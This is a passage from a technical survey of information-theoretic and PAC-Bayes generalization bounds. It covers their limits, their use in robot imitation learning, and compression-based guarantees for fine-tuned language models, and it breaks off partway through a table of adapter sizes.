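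$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(W)-\hat L(W)\big]\le I(W;S)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}\big[e^{\lambda(L(W)-\hat L(W))}\big]\le I(W;S)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The last step is easy because a policy's gap on a fresh sample is only sampling noise. Dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the best value, $\lambda=\sqrt{2n\,I(W;S)}/\sigma$, leaves

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(W;S)}{n}}.$$

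The absolute value is allowed because the same argument works with the sign of the gap reversed.

The team in the earlier example tested 1,000 coin-flipping policies on the same 100 cases and picked the one with the fewest failures. Its choice can share at most $\log 1000\approx6.9$ nats of information with the sample, so the average gap is at most 18.6 points. The true average is about 16 points. If the team had picked its policy before looking at the results, the choice would share no information with the sample, and the bound would be zero.

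Xu and Raginsky credit the original result to Russo and Zou, who proved it for a finite list of candidates. Russo and Zou's bound uses the mutual information between $W$ and the candidates' empirical losses. This quantity never exceeds $I(W;S)$ but is usually harder to calculate.

Mutual-information bounds guarantee a small average gap for some training procedures. If a learner draws its policy from the Gibbs posterior described earlier, which reweights a prior by $e^{-\lambda\hat L}$, the average gap is at most $\lambda/(2n)$ for losses between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=100$ and $n=1000$ this is 0.05, however many parameters the policy has. However, a small $\lambda$ leaves much of the posterior's weight on policies that fit the data badly.

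Rounding the trained weights or adding noise to them cannot increase $I(W;S)$. If a pipeline uses the same data several times, for instance to choose an architecture and then to train it, the total information it reveals about the data is the sum of what each stage adds to the earlier ones.

### The best prior on average

Let $Q_S$ be the posterior that the learner produces from sample $S$, and $\bar Q$ the average of these posteriors over all samples. For any prior $P$, Xu and Raginsky use the identity

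$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)\big]=I(W;S)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P).$$

The last term is zero when $P$ is $\bar Q$, the ideal prior that Catoni identified, and otherwise it is the amount added by using a worse prior.

The learner that sees one comparison and follows it with probability 0.9 has a posterior of 90 to 10 after one outcome and 10 to 90 after the other. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average posterior is 50 to 50, and using that as the prior gives a KL of 0.37 nats either way. If an engineer expects A to win and sets the prior at 80 to 20 instead, the KL is 0.04 nats if A wins and 1.15 if B wins. The average is then 0.59 nats, and the extra 0.22 comes from the worse prior.

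*Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds alike from a single inequality due to Tong Zhang.

### An average can hide bad samples

A bound on the average gap still allows a large gap on some samples. For example, the average is 5 points if nine samples out of ten have no gap and the tenth has a gap of 50 points. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average. Xu and Raginsky prevent this by bounding the average absolute gap, which only requires replacing $I(W;S)$ with $I(W;S)+\log2$.

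Rare bad samples are harder to exclude. Xu and Raginsky prove that the gap is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I(W;S)}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\right).$$

Suppose the mutual information between the learner's output and its sample is 10 nats, and we want a generalisation gap of at most 10 percentage points. This theorem then requires about 40,700 cases at $\delta=0.05$ and two million at $\delta=0.001$. With a KL of 10, the square-root PAC-Bayes bound requires about 850 and 1,050 respectively.

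However, the 10 nats in the PAC-Bayes bound is the KL on the sample actually drawn, while the 10 nats of mutual information is an average over samples. That average could come from a KL of zero on 95% of samples and 200 nats on the rest, and the mutual-information bound divides by $\delta$ to allow for that possibility. For a robot trained once, on one set of demonstrations, the PAC-Bayes bound is usually more useful.

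### When the information is infinite

Mutual-information bounds can be infinite, and therefore useless, even for learners that don't overfit much. Suppose a car learns its braking distance by taking the largest distance labelled "brake" in its sample. If distances are real numbers, the learned threshold reproduces one data point to infinitely many digits, so $I(W;S)$ is infinite. The same happens to a learner that outputs the average of $n$ Gaussian measurements, because the average is an exact function of the data.

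One repair measures the information that the policy shares with each case separately. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) proves a bound of this kind,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(W;Z_i)},$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th case. With 100 Gaussian measurements, the average shares only 0.005 nats with any single one, since the other 99 blur its contribution. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound falls from infinity to 5 points. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) fills in the range between one case and the whole sample by measuring information with a random subset.

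This doesn't help the car. Each case has some chance of being the one that the learner copies exactly, so $I(W;Z_i)$ is still infinite.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, take a different approach. Imagine $n$ pairs of cases, and let a coin flip decide which member of each pair goes into the training set. The other member is a "ghost" that exists only in the analysis. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is what the trained policy reveals about the coin flips to someone who already knows all $2n$ cases. It measures how well an observer could recognise the training data, not how much of it the observer could reconstruct. Each case can contribute at most one bit, so CMI never exceeds $n\log 2$. For a loss between 0 and 1,

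$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

This is the averaged counterpart of the conditional PAC-Bayes bounds above, in which the prior may depend on a pool of $2n$ cases.

Steinke and Zakynthinou show that a learner whose output depends on only $k$ of its $n$ training cases has a CMI of at most $k\log(2n)$. The car's threshold depends on one case, so with 1,000 examples its CMI is at most 7.6 nats and its average gap is at most 12.3 points. Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that the average population loss is at most twice the average training loss plus $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$. The car makes no training errors, so its average population error is at most 2.3%.

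But CMI fails on the Gaussian average. Different subsets of real-valued measurements have different averages, so the exact output identifies every coin flip and CMI reaches its maximum. Each repair works for only one of these two learners.

### Good learners that reveal their data

Both repairs fail when the learner averages high-dimensional vectors. Suppose that each case is a vector of a million coordinates, each $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ at random, and that the learner returns the average of 100 such vectors. The average's inner product with a training vector is about 0.01, and with a new vector about zero, give or take 0.0001, so anyone who has the average can tell which vectors went into it. The CMI is therefore at its maximum of 69 nats. If the loss is the squared distance from the learned vector to a case, the resulting bound exceeds the whole range of the loss, although the generalisation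 gap is only 0.02.

Three papers show that even a cleverer learner cannot, in general, be accurate without revealing so much. They study stochastic convex optimisation, in which the loss is a convex function of the parameters and changes at a limited rate, and the parameters usually lie in a ball of fixed radius. In this setting, well-designed algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, whatever the number of parameters. This makes it a clean model of learning with more parameters than data.

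Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that for every accurate learner there is a distribution on which

$$I(W;S)\ge\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5 n^6}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For a fixed accuracy and sample size, the information grows in proportion to the dimension, although the number of cases needed to learn does not. The individual-sample bound fails too. Livni's construction uses the squared distance of the example above, a problem so easy that textbook bounds based on the class of predictors already give a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. Adding noise to the output doesn't rescue the bound, because noise strong enough to erase the information also ruins the accuracy.

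Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) prove in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* that mutual-information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds, including conditional PAC-Bayes bounds, fail to recover the known optimal rate for gradient descent.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, extend the result for CMI to every accurate learner. They construct a problem in which any learner that reaches error $\varepsilon$ has, on some distribution, a CMI of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Since $1/\varepsilon^2$ is also the optimal sample size, $\mathrm{CMI}/n$ stays constant and the bound doesn't shrink as the data grow. Measuring CMI separately for each training case doesn't improve the bound. Their proof builds an adversary that uses the learned parameters to identify a constant fraction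 of the training set and almost never mistakes a fresh case for a training case.

The most direct reply is to bound a simplified copy of the learner. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) projects the learned parameters onto a random low-dimensional space, adds noise and projects back. The original learner's generalisation gap is then at most a CMI term for the simplified copy plus the difference between the original's gap and the copy's. On the counterexamples of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, projection onto a single random direction is enough, and the bound becomes $8LR/\sqrt n$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes and $R$ is the radius of the ball. The paper also cites earlier work in which lossy compression fixed the mutual-information bound on the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues.

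This shows that the failure is not inherent in the information-theoretic approach. It adds little assurance about the counterexamples, since Livni had already noted that standard arguments yield the $1/\sqrt n$ rate there.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that good generalisation doesn't require memorisation, because their simplified copy has a similar gap and no adversary can trace its training data. This is consistent with the tracing theorem of Attias and colleagues, which requires the parameters to stay within the ball, because the copy's parameters may lie far outside it.

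These lower bounds all concern a worst-case distribution, which may differ for each learner, so they do not establish that a particular robot policy or reward model has a large CMI. But they show that a learner can reveal its training data and still generalise well, so a successful attack that identifies training examples is not by itself evidence of a large generalisation gap.

### Information inside the policy

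Work on robot imitation often uses mutual information to measure how much a policy's internal representation retains about an observation. This quantity is $I(X;Z)$, where $X$ is the observation and $Z$ is the representation, such as the output of the policy's image encoder. Under the information-bottleneck principle, $Z$ should keep whatever predicts the expert's action $A$ and discard the rest, such as the colour of the table. Unlike $I(W;S)$, which concerns how the whole policy would vary from one training set to another, $I(X;Z)$ concerns how one finished policy treats different inputs.

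A small $I(X;Z)$ does not by itself prevent overfitting. An encoder could store all 10,000 training images and output "grasp" or "wait" correctly for each, but output "wait" for every other image. Its representation would hold at most one bit. It would make no training errors, but it would fail on half of new images if half of them call for a grasp.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a conjectured bound that this encoder violates:

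$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At one bit and $\delta=0.05$ it would limit the gap to 1.7 points, when the true gap is 50. Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that the original argument was incomplete and treated the encoder as fixed before anyone drew the training data. They prove two replacements. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

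$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid A)+1}{n}}\quad\text{or}\quad\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid A)+I(\phi;S)+1}{n}}.$$

The left-hand bound applies to an encoder trained on other data and then frozen. The right-hand bound allows the encoder $\phi$ to learn from the sample. The term $I(X;Z\mid A)$ is the information the representation retains about the observation beyond what the action reveals. The extra term, $I(\phi;S)$, is the mutual information between the encoder and the training data. It is large for the encoder that stores 10,000 images, and it brings back the difficulties of the earlier sections. The main theorems assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, which keeps the information finite on a digital computer.

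*Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (Wang, 2025) restates both theorems for robot policies and draws practical advice from them. Freezing a large pretrained vision model removes $I(\phi;S)$, so Wang recommends freezing or lightly fine-tuning it, provided the training loss stays comparable. This condition matters because frozen encoders and compressed representations often fit the demonstrations less well, as Wang also notes, and a small generalisation gap doesn't help if the training loss is large.

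Wang also argues that experts should demonstrate varied actions for the same observation. This is supposed to flatten the likelihood around the trained parameters, which would lower an upper bound on $I(\phi;S)$. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how much a probability density can vary from point to point, but the inequality only limits the probabilities of events. A density can still have a tall, narrow spike that contains almost no probability. The advice may still be good, but this proof doesn't establish it, and the paper has no experiments.

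In *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) test the effect of adding a penalty $\beta I(X;Z)$ to the behaviour-cloning loss, where $X$ now stands for the concatenated features of the camera images, the robot's own state and any instruction. The penalty raised the average success rate of all ten baselines tested in simulation. On CortexBench, a set of single-task simulations, a policy with a ResNet image encoder improved from 73.4% to 78.1%. On LIBERO, where robots follow language instructions, a transformer policy improved from 48.2% to 53.8%.

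Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between three random seeds. On CortexBench, Bai and colleagues selected the checkpoint with the highest success rate in evaluation, which inflates scores for both the penalised and unpenalised policies. The penalised policies also had an extra setting to tune, $\beta$.

Even taken at face value, the results support the training method, not the bound. The theorems limit the gap in action-prediction loss on the expert's observations, whereas the experiments measure how often the robot completes its task when acting on its own. Bai and colleagues report that on one LIBERO suite the penalty cut $I(X;Z)$ to a quarter while success rose by 7.7 points, but they don't report the generalisation gap or $I(\phi;S)$. They also estimate $I(X;Z)$ with a method that bounds it from below, so the estimate may be too low and cannot give a valid upper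 limit. Kawaguchi and colleagues come closer to testing their theory. They find that estimates of the main terms in their bounds predict the measured gap well across a range of networks.

Bai and colleagues and Kawaguchi and colleagues quote a theorem from the earlier literature differently. Bai and colleagues give a bound with $2I(X;Z)$, where Kawaguchi and colleagues give $2^{I(X;Z)}$. For a representation that keeps 20 bits, with 10,000 cases, the first gives a limit of 4.7 points and the second a limit of 724 points.

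### Blindfolded demonstrators

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, apply the bottleneck to the human demonstrator. They hide part of the scene from the demonstrator but train the policy on the full observations. A person who can see a whole maze walks straight to the goal by a route specific to that maze, whereas someone who sees only the nearest squares has to search, and a way of searching may work in other mazes.

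Their theorem concerns $m$ training tasks drawn independently from a distribution of tasks, with $n$ demonstrations of each. Let $T$ be the task and $Z$ the demonstrator's internal representation. With high probability, the cloned policy's average regret on new tasks is at most of order

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(K/\delta)\;I(T;Z)}{m}}+\frac{\log(mM/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

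$R$ is the largest total reward, $H$ the horizon, $K$ the number of possible actions and $M$ the number of candidate policies. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$ is how often the demonstrator departs from an optimal policy, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is the cloned policy's error rate on the training data. The theorem assumes a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is one of the candidates. More demonstrations of the same tasks shrink only the last term. Reducing the square root requires collecting more tasks or telling the demonstrator less about each. If the reward depends only on reaching the goal, a slow search can still be optimal, and in that case withholding information from the demonstrator does not increase $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$.

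In the videogame experiments, 20 volunteers played 200 levels each of Maze and Heist, two games from the Procgen benchmark, once with the mask and once without. Heist adds locked doors and keys. Policies cloned from the two kinds of demonstration scored about equally on the training levels, but on new levels the blindfolded version did better in both games. A smaller Maze experiment with 100 training levels included a control for the amount of data. Reaching the goal earns 10 points:

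| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, extra data | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The standard deviation over ten training seeds was below 0.5 in every row, so neither chance nor the number of steps is a likely explanation.

The physical experiment used a robot arm that inserts pegs of ten shapes into matching holes. The demonstrators steered it by watching images from cameras on its wrist, and the blindfold masked the hole. Zisselman and colleagues trained policies on two to five shapes, with 400 demonstrations per shape, and made 24 insertion attempts for each shape in testing. They also tried a cruder blindfold, random noise added to the demonstrator's images. These are the success rates for policies trained on the square and the star:

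| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The improvement on new shapes, from below about 20% to nearly 100%, is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 24 attempts per shape. However, Zisselman and colleagues gave the peg demonstrations themselves and knew the hypothesis, which may have biased the results.

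The theorem explains less of this than it appears to. It assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not cover the arm, which moves continuously. It does apply to the mazes, but the bound is vacuous there. With 200 levels, four actions, a horizon of 500, $\delta=0.05$ and only one nat of task information, the square-root term times $RH$ is about 148, although regret cannot exceed 1 on the same scale.

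The proof, which adapts the frozen-encoder theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues, also has two weak steps. First, that theorem describes a predictor that receives its input only through $Z$, but the cloned policy sees the unmasked images. It can therefore fit details of the training tasks that the demonstrator never used, and the proof does not justify applying the theorem in this case. Second, the original bound has terms that remain when the information is zero. Zisselman and colleagues absorb them into a constant that multiplies the information, which makes the benefit of a stricter blindfold look unlimited.

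Other explanations fit the experiments at least as well. A searching demonstrator takes wrong turns and recovers from them, so the recordings include situations that a direct route never reaches. DAgger gets the same benefit by asking the teacher about states the student has visited. This added variety would also explain why the blindfold helped on the square and the star, which were training shapes. The step-matched control in the maze doesn't rule out this explanation, because a thousand steps along direct routes include less variety than a thousand steps of searching. Searching may also be easier to imitate. A small network may be able to learn "try the next opening" but not how to compute the shortest path through a maze from a 64-by-64 image. And since the score counts reaching the goal at any speed, a policy that keeps searching gets more chances to succeed.

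Zisselman and colleagues did not measure $I(T;Z)$, so they could not test whether performance varies with it. The noise experiment suggests that the relation isn't simple. Raising the noise limit from 100 to 170 presumably gave the demonstrators less information about the shape. Their movements became more varied and their success rate barely changed, but the learned policy's success rate fell from 96% to 58% on the plus and from 79% to 62% on the ellipse. Perhaps the noisier demonstrations were clumsier in ways that the demonstrators' success rate doesn't capture, which would raise $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$ in the theorem.

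## How tight are the bounds computed for real policies?

A bound is tight if the performance it guarantees is close to the measured performance. Researchers have computed such guarantees for robots since about 2018 and for large language models more recently, and the better ones fall 1 to 11 percentage points short of the measured success rate. They achieved this by limiting how much the policy learns from the data used to compute the guarantee. In most of the examples below, what it learns from that data fits into a handful of numbers or an adapter file of less than a kilobyte.

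### Obstacles, objects and a drone

Majumdar and colleagues started with a simulated wheeled robot that drives at a fixed speed through a field of 20 to 40 cylinders and steers by the distances it senses along 20 rays. The candidate policies were 50 versions of one steering rule, with a uniform prior over them. No distribution over 50 rules can have a KL above $\log 50\approx3.9$ from the uniform one, so the complexity penalty stays small whatever the robot learns. These were the guarantees at $\delta=0.01$, next to collision-free rates measured in 100,000 new environments:

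| Training environments | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A hundredfold increase in data left the policy almost unchanged but raised the guarantee by eight percentage points. Using a more flexible policy lowered the guarantee. With ten adjustable steering parameters instead of the fixed list, a robot trained in 100 environments avoided collisions 92.5% of the time, but the guarantee was only 77.6%.

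The same team trained a neural network to grasp household objects from depth images. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained without the KL penalty lifted 78.0% and had no guarantee. Almost half of the 11-point gap between the guaranteed and measured rates probably comes from estimating the average training cost with only 1,000 sampled policies, rather than from learning. At a failure rate near 18%, the margin for that estimate is about 5 points. With 25,000 samples it would be about 1 point.

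The hardware test used a small drone with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, computed from 1,000 simulated environments. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it, since a drone with a true success rate of 75% would succeed at least 18 times in about 9% of such tests. The drone also had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a sensor would have measured.

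Majumdar and colleagues also computed guarantees that allow for a limited change of environment. They trained the wheeled robot among obstacles that tended to be small and tested it where all sizes were equally common. Their formula needs an upper limit on the KL divergence of the new distribution of environments from the old one, which is separate from the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Here the limit was 0.082 nats, a small shift. With 5,000 environments, the guarantee was 80.3% for any new distribution within that limit, about 13 points lower than the 93.0% for the original distribution alone. The measured rate among the larger obstacles was 91.8%. The team could calculate the divergence because it had written both distributions itself, which nobody can do for real homes or users.

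### A prior made from demonstrations

Majumdar and colleagues suggested learning the prior from a human expert. Ren and colleagues did so and, to their knowledge, gave the first generalisation guarantees for imitation-learned robot policies that use camera images and neural networks. They clone an expert's behaviour into a network whose output depends on a short random vector, freeze the network, and then adjust only the distribution over that vector in new simulated environments. The vector has ten numbers for grasping mugs and for driving through a furnished room, and five for pushing boxes to a target.

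The table gives their results at $\delta=0.01$. "Cloned" is the success rate of the prior, before any fine-tuning.

| Task | Fresh environments | Guaranteed | Cloned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 98.4% |
| Pushing, easy | 500 | 86.1% | 84.2% | 92.9% |
| Pushing, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| Pushing, easy | 2,000 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
| Pushing, hard | 500 | 75.4% | 74.9% | 86.3% |
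| Pushing, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
| Pushing, hard | 2,000 | 81.0% | 74.9% | 86.4% |
| Navigation | 500 | 72.3% | 65.4% | 79.1% |
| Navigation | 1,000 | 74.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

In every row, the guaranteed success rate of the fine-tuned policy is higher than the measured success rate of the cloned one. If the measured rates are accurate, this proves that fine-tuning helped.

The mug result depends on which version of the bound one reports. Ren and colleagues minimise the square-root form during training but report the inverted binary KL. With $N=500$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square-root penalty at a KL of zero is

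$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\sqrt{500}/0.01)}{2\times500}}\approx0.092.$$

This form of the bound can guarantee a success rate of at most 90.8%, even for a policy that never failed in training and never moved from its prior. The corresponding limit on the failure rate is at least 0.092, so this form cannot produce the reported limit of 0.070.

The paper's appendix lists the final distribution over the ten grasping numbers, from which the KL works out to 3.7 nats. (The appendix labels this distribution as the result for 1,000 environments, but the main text gives 500.) With 500 environments and a training failure rate of 1.6%, the same as in the test, the inverted form gives the reported 7.0%, including the margin for estimating the training cost from sampled policies. The square-root form would give about 13%.

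The same calculation gives KLs of 5.4 and 4.7 nats for the two pushing tasks and 7.7 for navigation. The bound adds $\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)$ to each, which is between 8.5 and 8.9. This term, which comes from requiring 99% confidence, therefore makes up more than half of the penalty, and it would apply even to a policy that had learned nothing from the fresh environments.

### What the robot certificates cover

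Only the fresh environments count towards $N$, and the demonstrations only shape the prior. The 300 grasps that Ren and colleagues recorded in about an hour, with separate environments and mugs, therefore do not appear in the formula.

Good demonstrations put successful policies within a few nats of the prior. In the navigation task, Ren and colleagues compared a prior that always drove through the same gap between the furniture with one that tried several routes. The two priors succeeded about equally often, but after fine-tuning, the single-route policy reached 70.6% and the multi-route policy reached 79.9%.

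The fresh environments also limit what the guarantee covers. All the mugs came from 50 shapes in a public library, which the team split between demonstrations, fine-tuning and testing and then rescaled at random. The 500 fine-tuning environments therefore share fewer than 50 basic shapes, and the theorem strictly covers only new sizes and positions of those shapes. The 98.4% was measured on mugs from the test split, so it is evidence that the policy also generalises to shapes not used in fine-tuning, which the theorem does not prove. Similarly, every navigation environment was the same room with a different table and chair.

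A real robot is further outside the theorem's scope, because the environments used to compute the guarantee were all simulated. Ren and colleagues ran the grasping policy three times on a physical arm with 25 real mugs. It succeeded on 25, 25 and 24 mugs, above the 93.0% guarantee. In the hard pushing task, the success rate was 80.0% in all three runs, just above the guarantee of 79.1%. In the easy pushing task, it was 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3%, so two of the three runs fell below the guarantee of 88.8%.

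Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall, but chance alone could also explain it. Each run had only 15 boxes, and a policy that succeeds 88.8% of the time would score 80% or less in about 23% of such runs. The comparison is also inexact, because the team scored simulated pushing by the box's final distance from the target, while the hardware figures look like counts of successes. These runs therefore don't refute the bound or confirm that it carries over to hardware.

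### Certificates and penalties since then

*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) continued this line of work by using generative models to construct the prior, so that a limited number of real environments could be used to compute the guarantee. Few other papers followed. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) cites five robot-learning works that use PAC-Bayes, the latest from 2023, and notes that such bounds have been used both as certificates and as training objectives.

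Some newer work certifies a policy after training instead. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) runs the finished policy for several new episodes and uses their rewards to compute a guarantee from a PAC-Bayes bound built up in stages. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) trains controllers on expert rollouts. One of its theorems bounds the imitation loss on new expert rollouts, treating each whole rollout as one case. A separate certificate, which doesn't rely on the imitation bound, covers the controller's own performance over a limited number of steps. This separation is sensible because the imitation loss covers only the states that the expert visits.

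Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, instead used the bound as a training penalty. They study diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of robot actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Normally a network learns to do this by predicting the noise added to an expert's actions during training. *PAC-DP* gives most of the network's weights a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed value and penalises the KL divergence of this distribution from a prior.

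They report no numerical guarantee, and their objective could not supply one:

- They multiply the KL by a factor between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the quantity they minimise is no longer an upper limit on anything. On most tasks, factors above $10^{-5}$ made the policies worse because the KL overwhelmed the rest of the objective.
- The theorem needs a bounded loss, but the squared error in predicting noise has no upper limit. They observe that it soon falls below 1 in training and leave it unclipped.
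- At test time they use the average weights, whereas the theorem covers weights drawn at random.

The full bound would almost certainly be vacuous, because its last term is at least $2\,\mathrm{KL}/N$. If each of the 140 training demonstrations is one independent case, this term exceeds 1 once the KL is above 70 nats, and 70 nats is a very small KL for a distribution over all of a network's weights.

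The penalty has mixed results as a training method. On a hard simulated task, hanging up a tool, the success rate rose from 40.1% to 73.8%, while random weights without the penalty reached 54.4%. On two other tasks the penalised policy succeeded less often than the ordinary one (90.0% against 92.0%, and 70.1% against 76.1%), although its noise-prediction error was much lower on both. So even a tight bound on that error would not have guaranteed success. On a real arm, the penalised policy succeeded in all 200 executions, but these were 20 planned movements repeated ten times each, and the ordinary policy was not tested.

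### Compressed language models

Language models have too many weights for a KL between Gaussians to give a useful bound, so their bounds use compression instead. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach to Arora and colleagues (2018) and Zhou and colleagues (2019), who measured a network's complexity by how far they could compress it. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues tightened the bounds with a universal prior, which gives higher probability to networks that shorter programs can produce. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, so the compression bound described earlier uses the size of a compressed file instead.

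Two years later Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which make up the adapter. They confined the adapter's entries to a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short list of coordinates describes the whole adapter.

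The bounds limit the language model's loss in predicting the next token of a text. Next-token training is behaviour cloning of human writers, so these are bounds for an imitation policy, but they cover only its predictions on human text, not what it does when it continues its own writing.

Such bounds can be non-vacuous and still weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) calls a bound non-vacuous if it beats random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, random guessing among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The bound was 14.84 bits, and the measured loss was 7.37. The model therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 165, while the bound guarantees 1 in 29,000 and random guessing gives 1 in 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

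### A policy that writes its own answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds how often a fine-tuned model's own answers are right, a quantity closer to what users care about. The models learn through reinforcement from automatic checkers, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code on tests.

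The random choice of tokens is an obstacle to a union bound. Two policies given the same prompt draw their responses from different distributions, so there is no common sample on which to compare them. Zhu and colleagues remove this obstacle with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step a language model gives every token $v$ a score $\ell_v$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. We get exactly the same probabilities if we draw an independent number $U_v$ between 0 and 1 for each token, set $G_v=-\log(-\log U_v)$, and pick the token with the largest

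$$\frac{\ell_v}{\tau}+G_v.$$

With two tokens, $\tau=1$ and a score difference of 1, the token with the better score wins 73% of the time. This probability again follows the Bradley-Terry formula, because the difference between two such noise terms has $\sigma$ as its cumulative distribution function.

The noise has the same distribution for every policy, so we can treat it as drawn in advance, along with the prompts. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy, so a union bound over compressed policies works as it does for an ordinary classifier. Majumdar and colleagues handled sensor noise similarly.

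Let $m$ be the number of prompts, $n$ the number of responses per prompt, and $C(h)$ the number of bits needed to describe adapter $h$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every adapter's expected reward $R(h)$ satisfies

$$R(h)\ge\hat R(h)-\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log2+2\log C(h)+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

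The 1 in the first bracket accounts for seeing only some prompts, and the $1/\sqrt n$ for seeing only some responses to each. Zhu and colleagues use 64 responses per prompt, which makes the bracket 1.125. To avoid generating millions of responses, they estimate $\hat R(h)$ from 4,096 prompts chosen at random from the data set. This lowers the guarantee by a further 2.2 points at $\delta=0.05$.

### Shrinking the adapter

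The guarantee requires a high reward and a tiny adapter, but tiny adapters are hard to train directly with reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues therefore train in stages, which they can do because the theorem holds for every adapter, regardless of how it was found.

They first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA adapter. Then a student, the same base model with a much smaller adapter, writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. Without this stage, the bounds were about 15% lower on average.

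The student's adapter uses TinyLoRA. For each of 249 weight matrices, a fixed procedure derives 16 possible corrections from the matrix itself and a random seed. Training sets only how much of each correction to apply, which takes 3,984 numbers in all. Zhu and colleagues round each number to one of five levels and compress the result. The decoder can regenerate everything else, so only the rounded numbers, the five levels (80 bits) and the choice of how many levels to use (4 bits) count towards $C(h)$.

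They apply the method to four data sets:

- mathematics, from school problems to the International Mathematical Olympiad
- programming tasks, checked with unit tests
- general knowledge, assembled from medical, legal and other question sets
- questions to translate into the database language SQL, where the model may query the database for up to five turns

The appendix gives the size of each adapter. The last column is the total penalty the formula gives for that size, including the 2.2 points for estimating the reward.

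| Domain | Prompts | Adapter, bits | Penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
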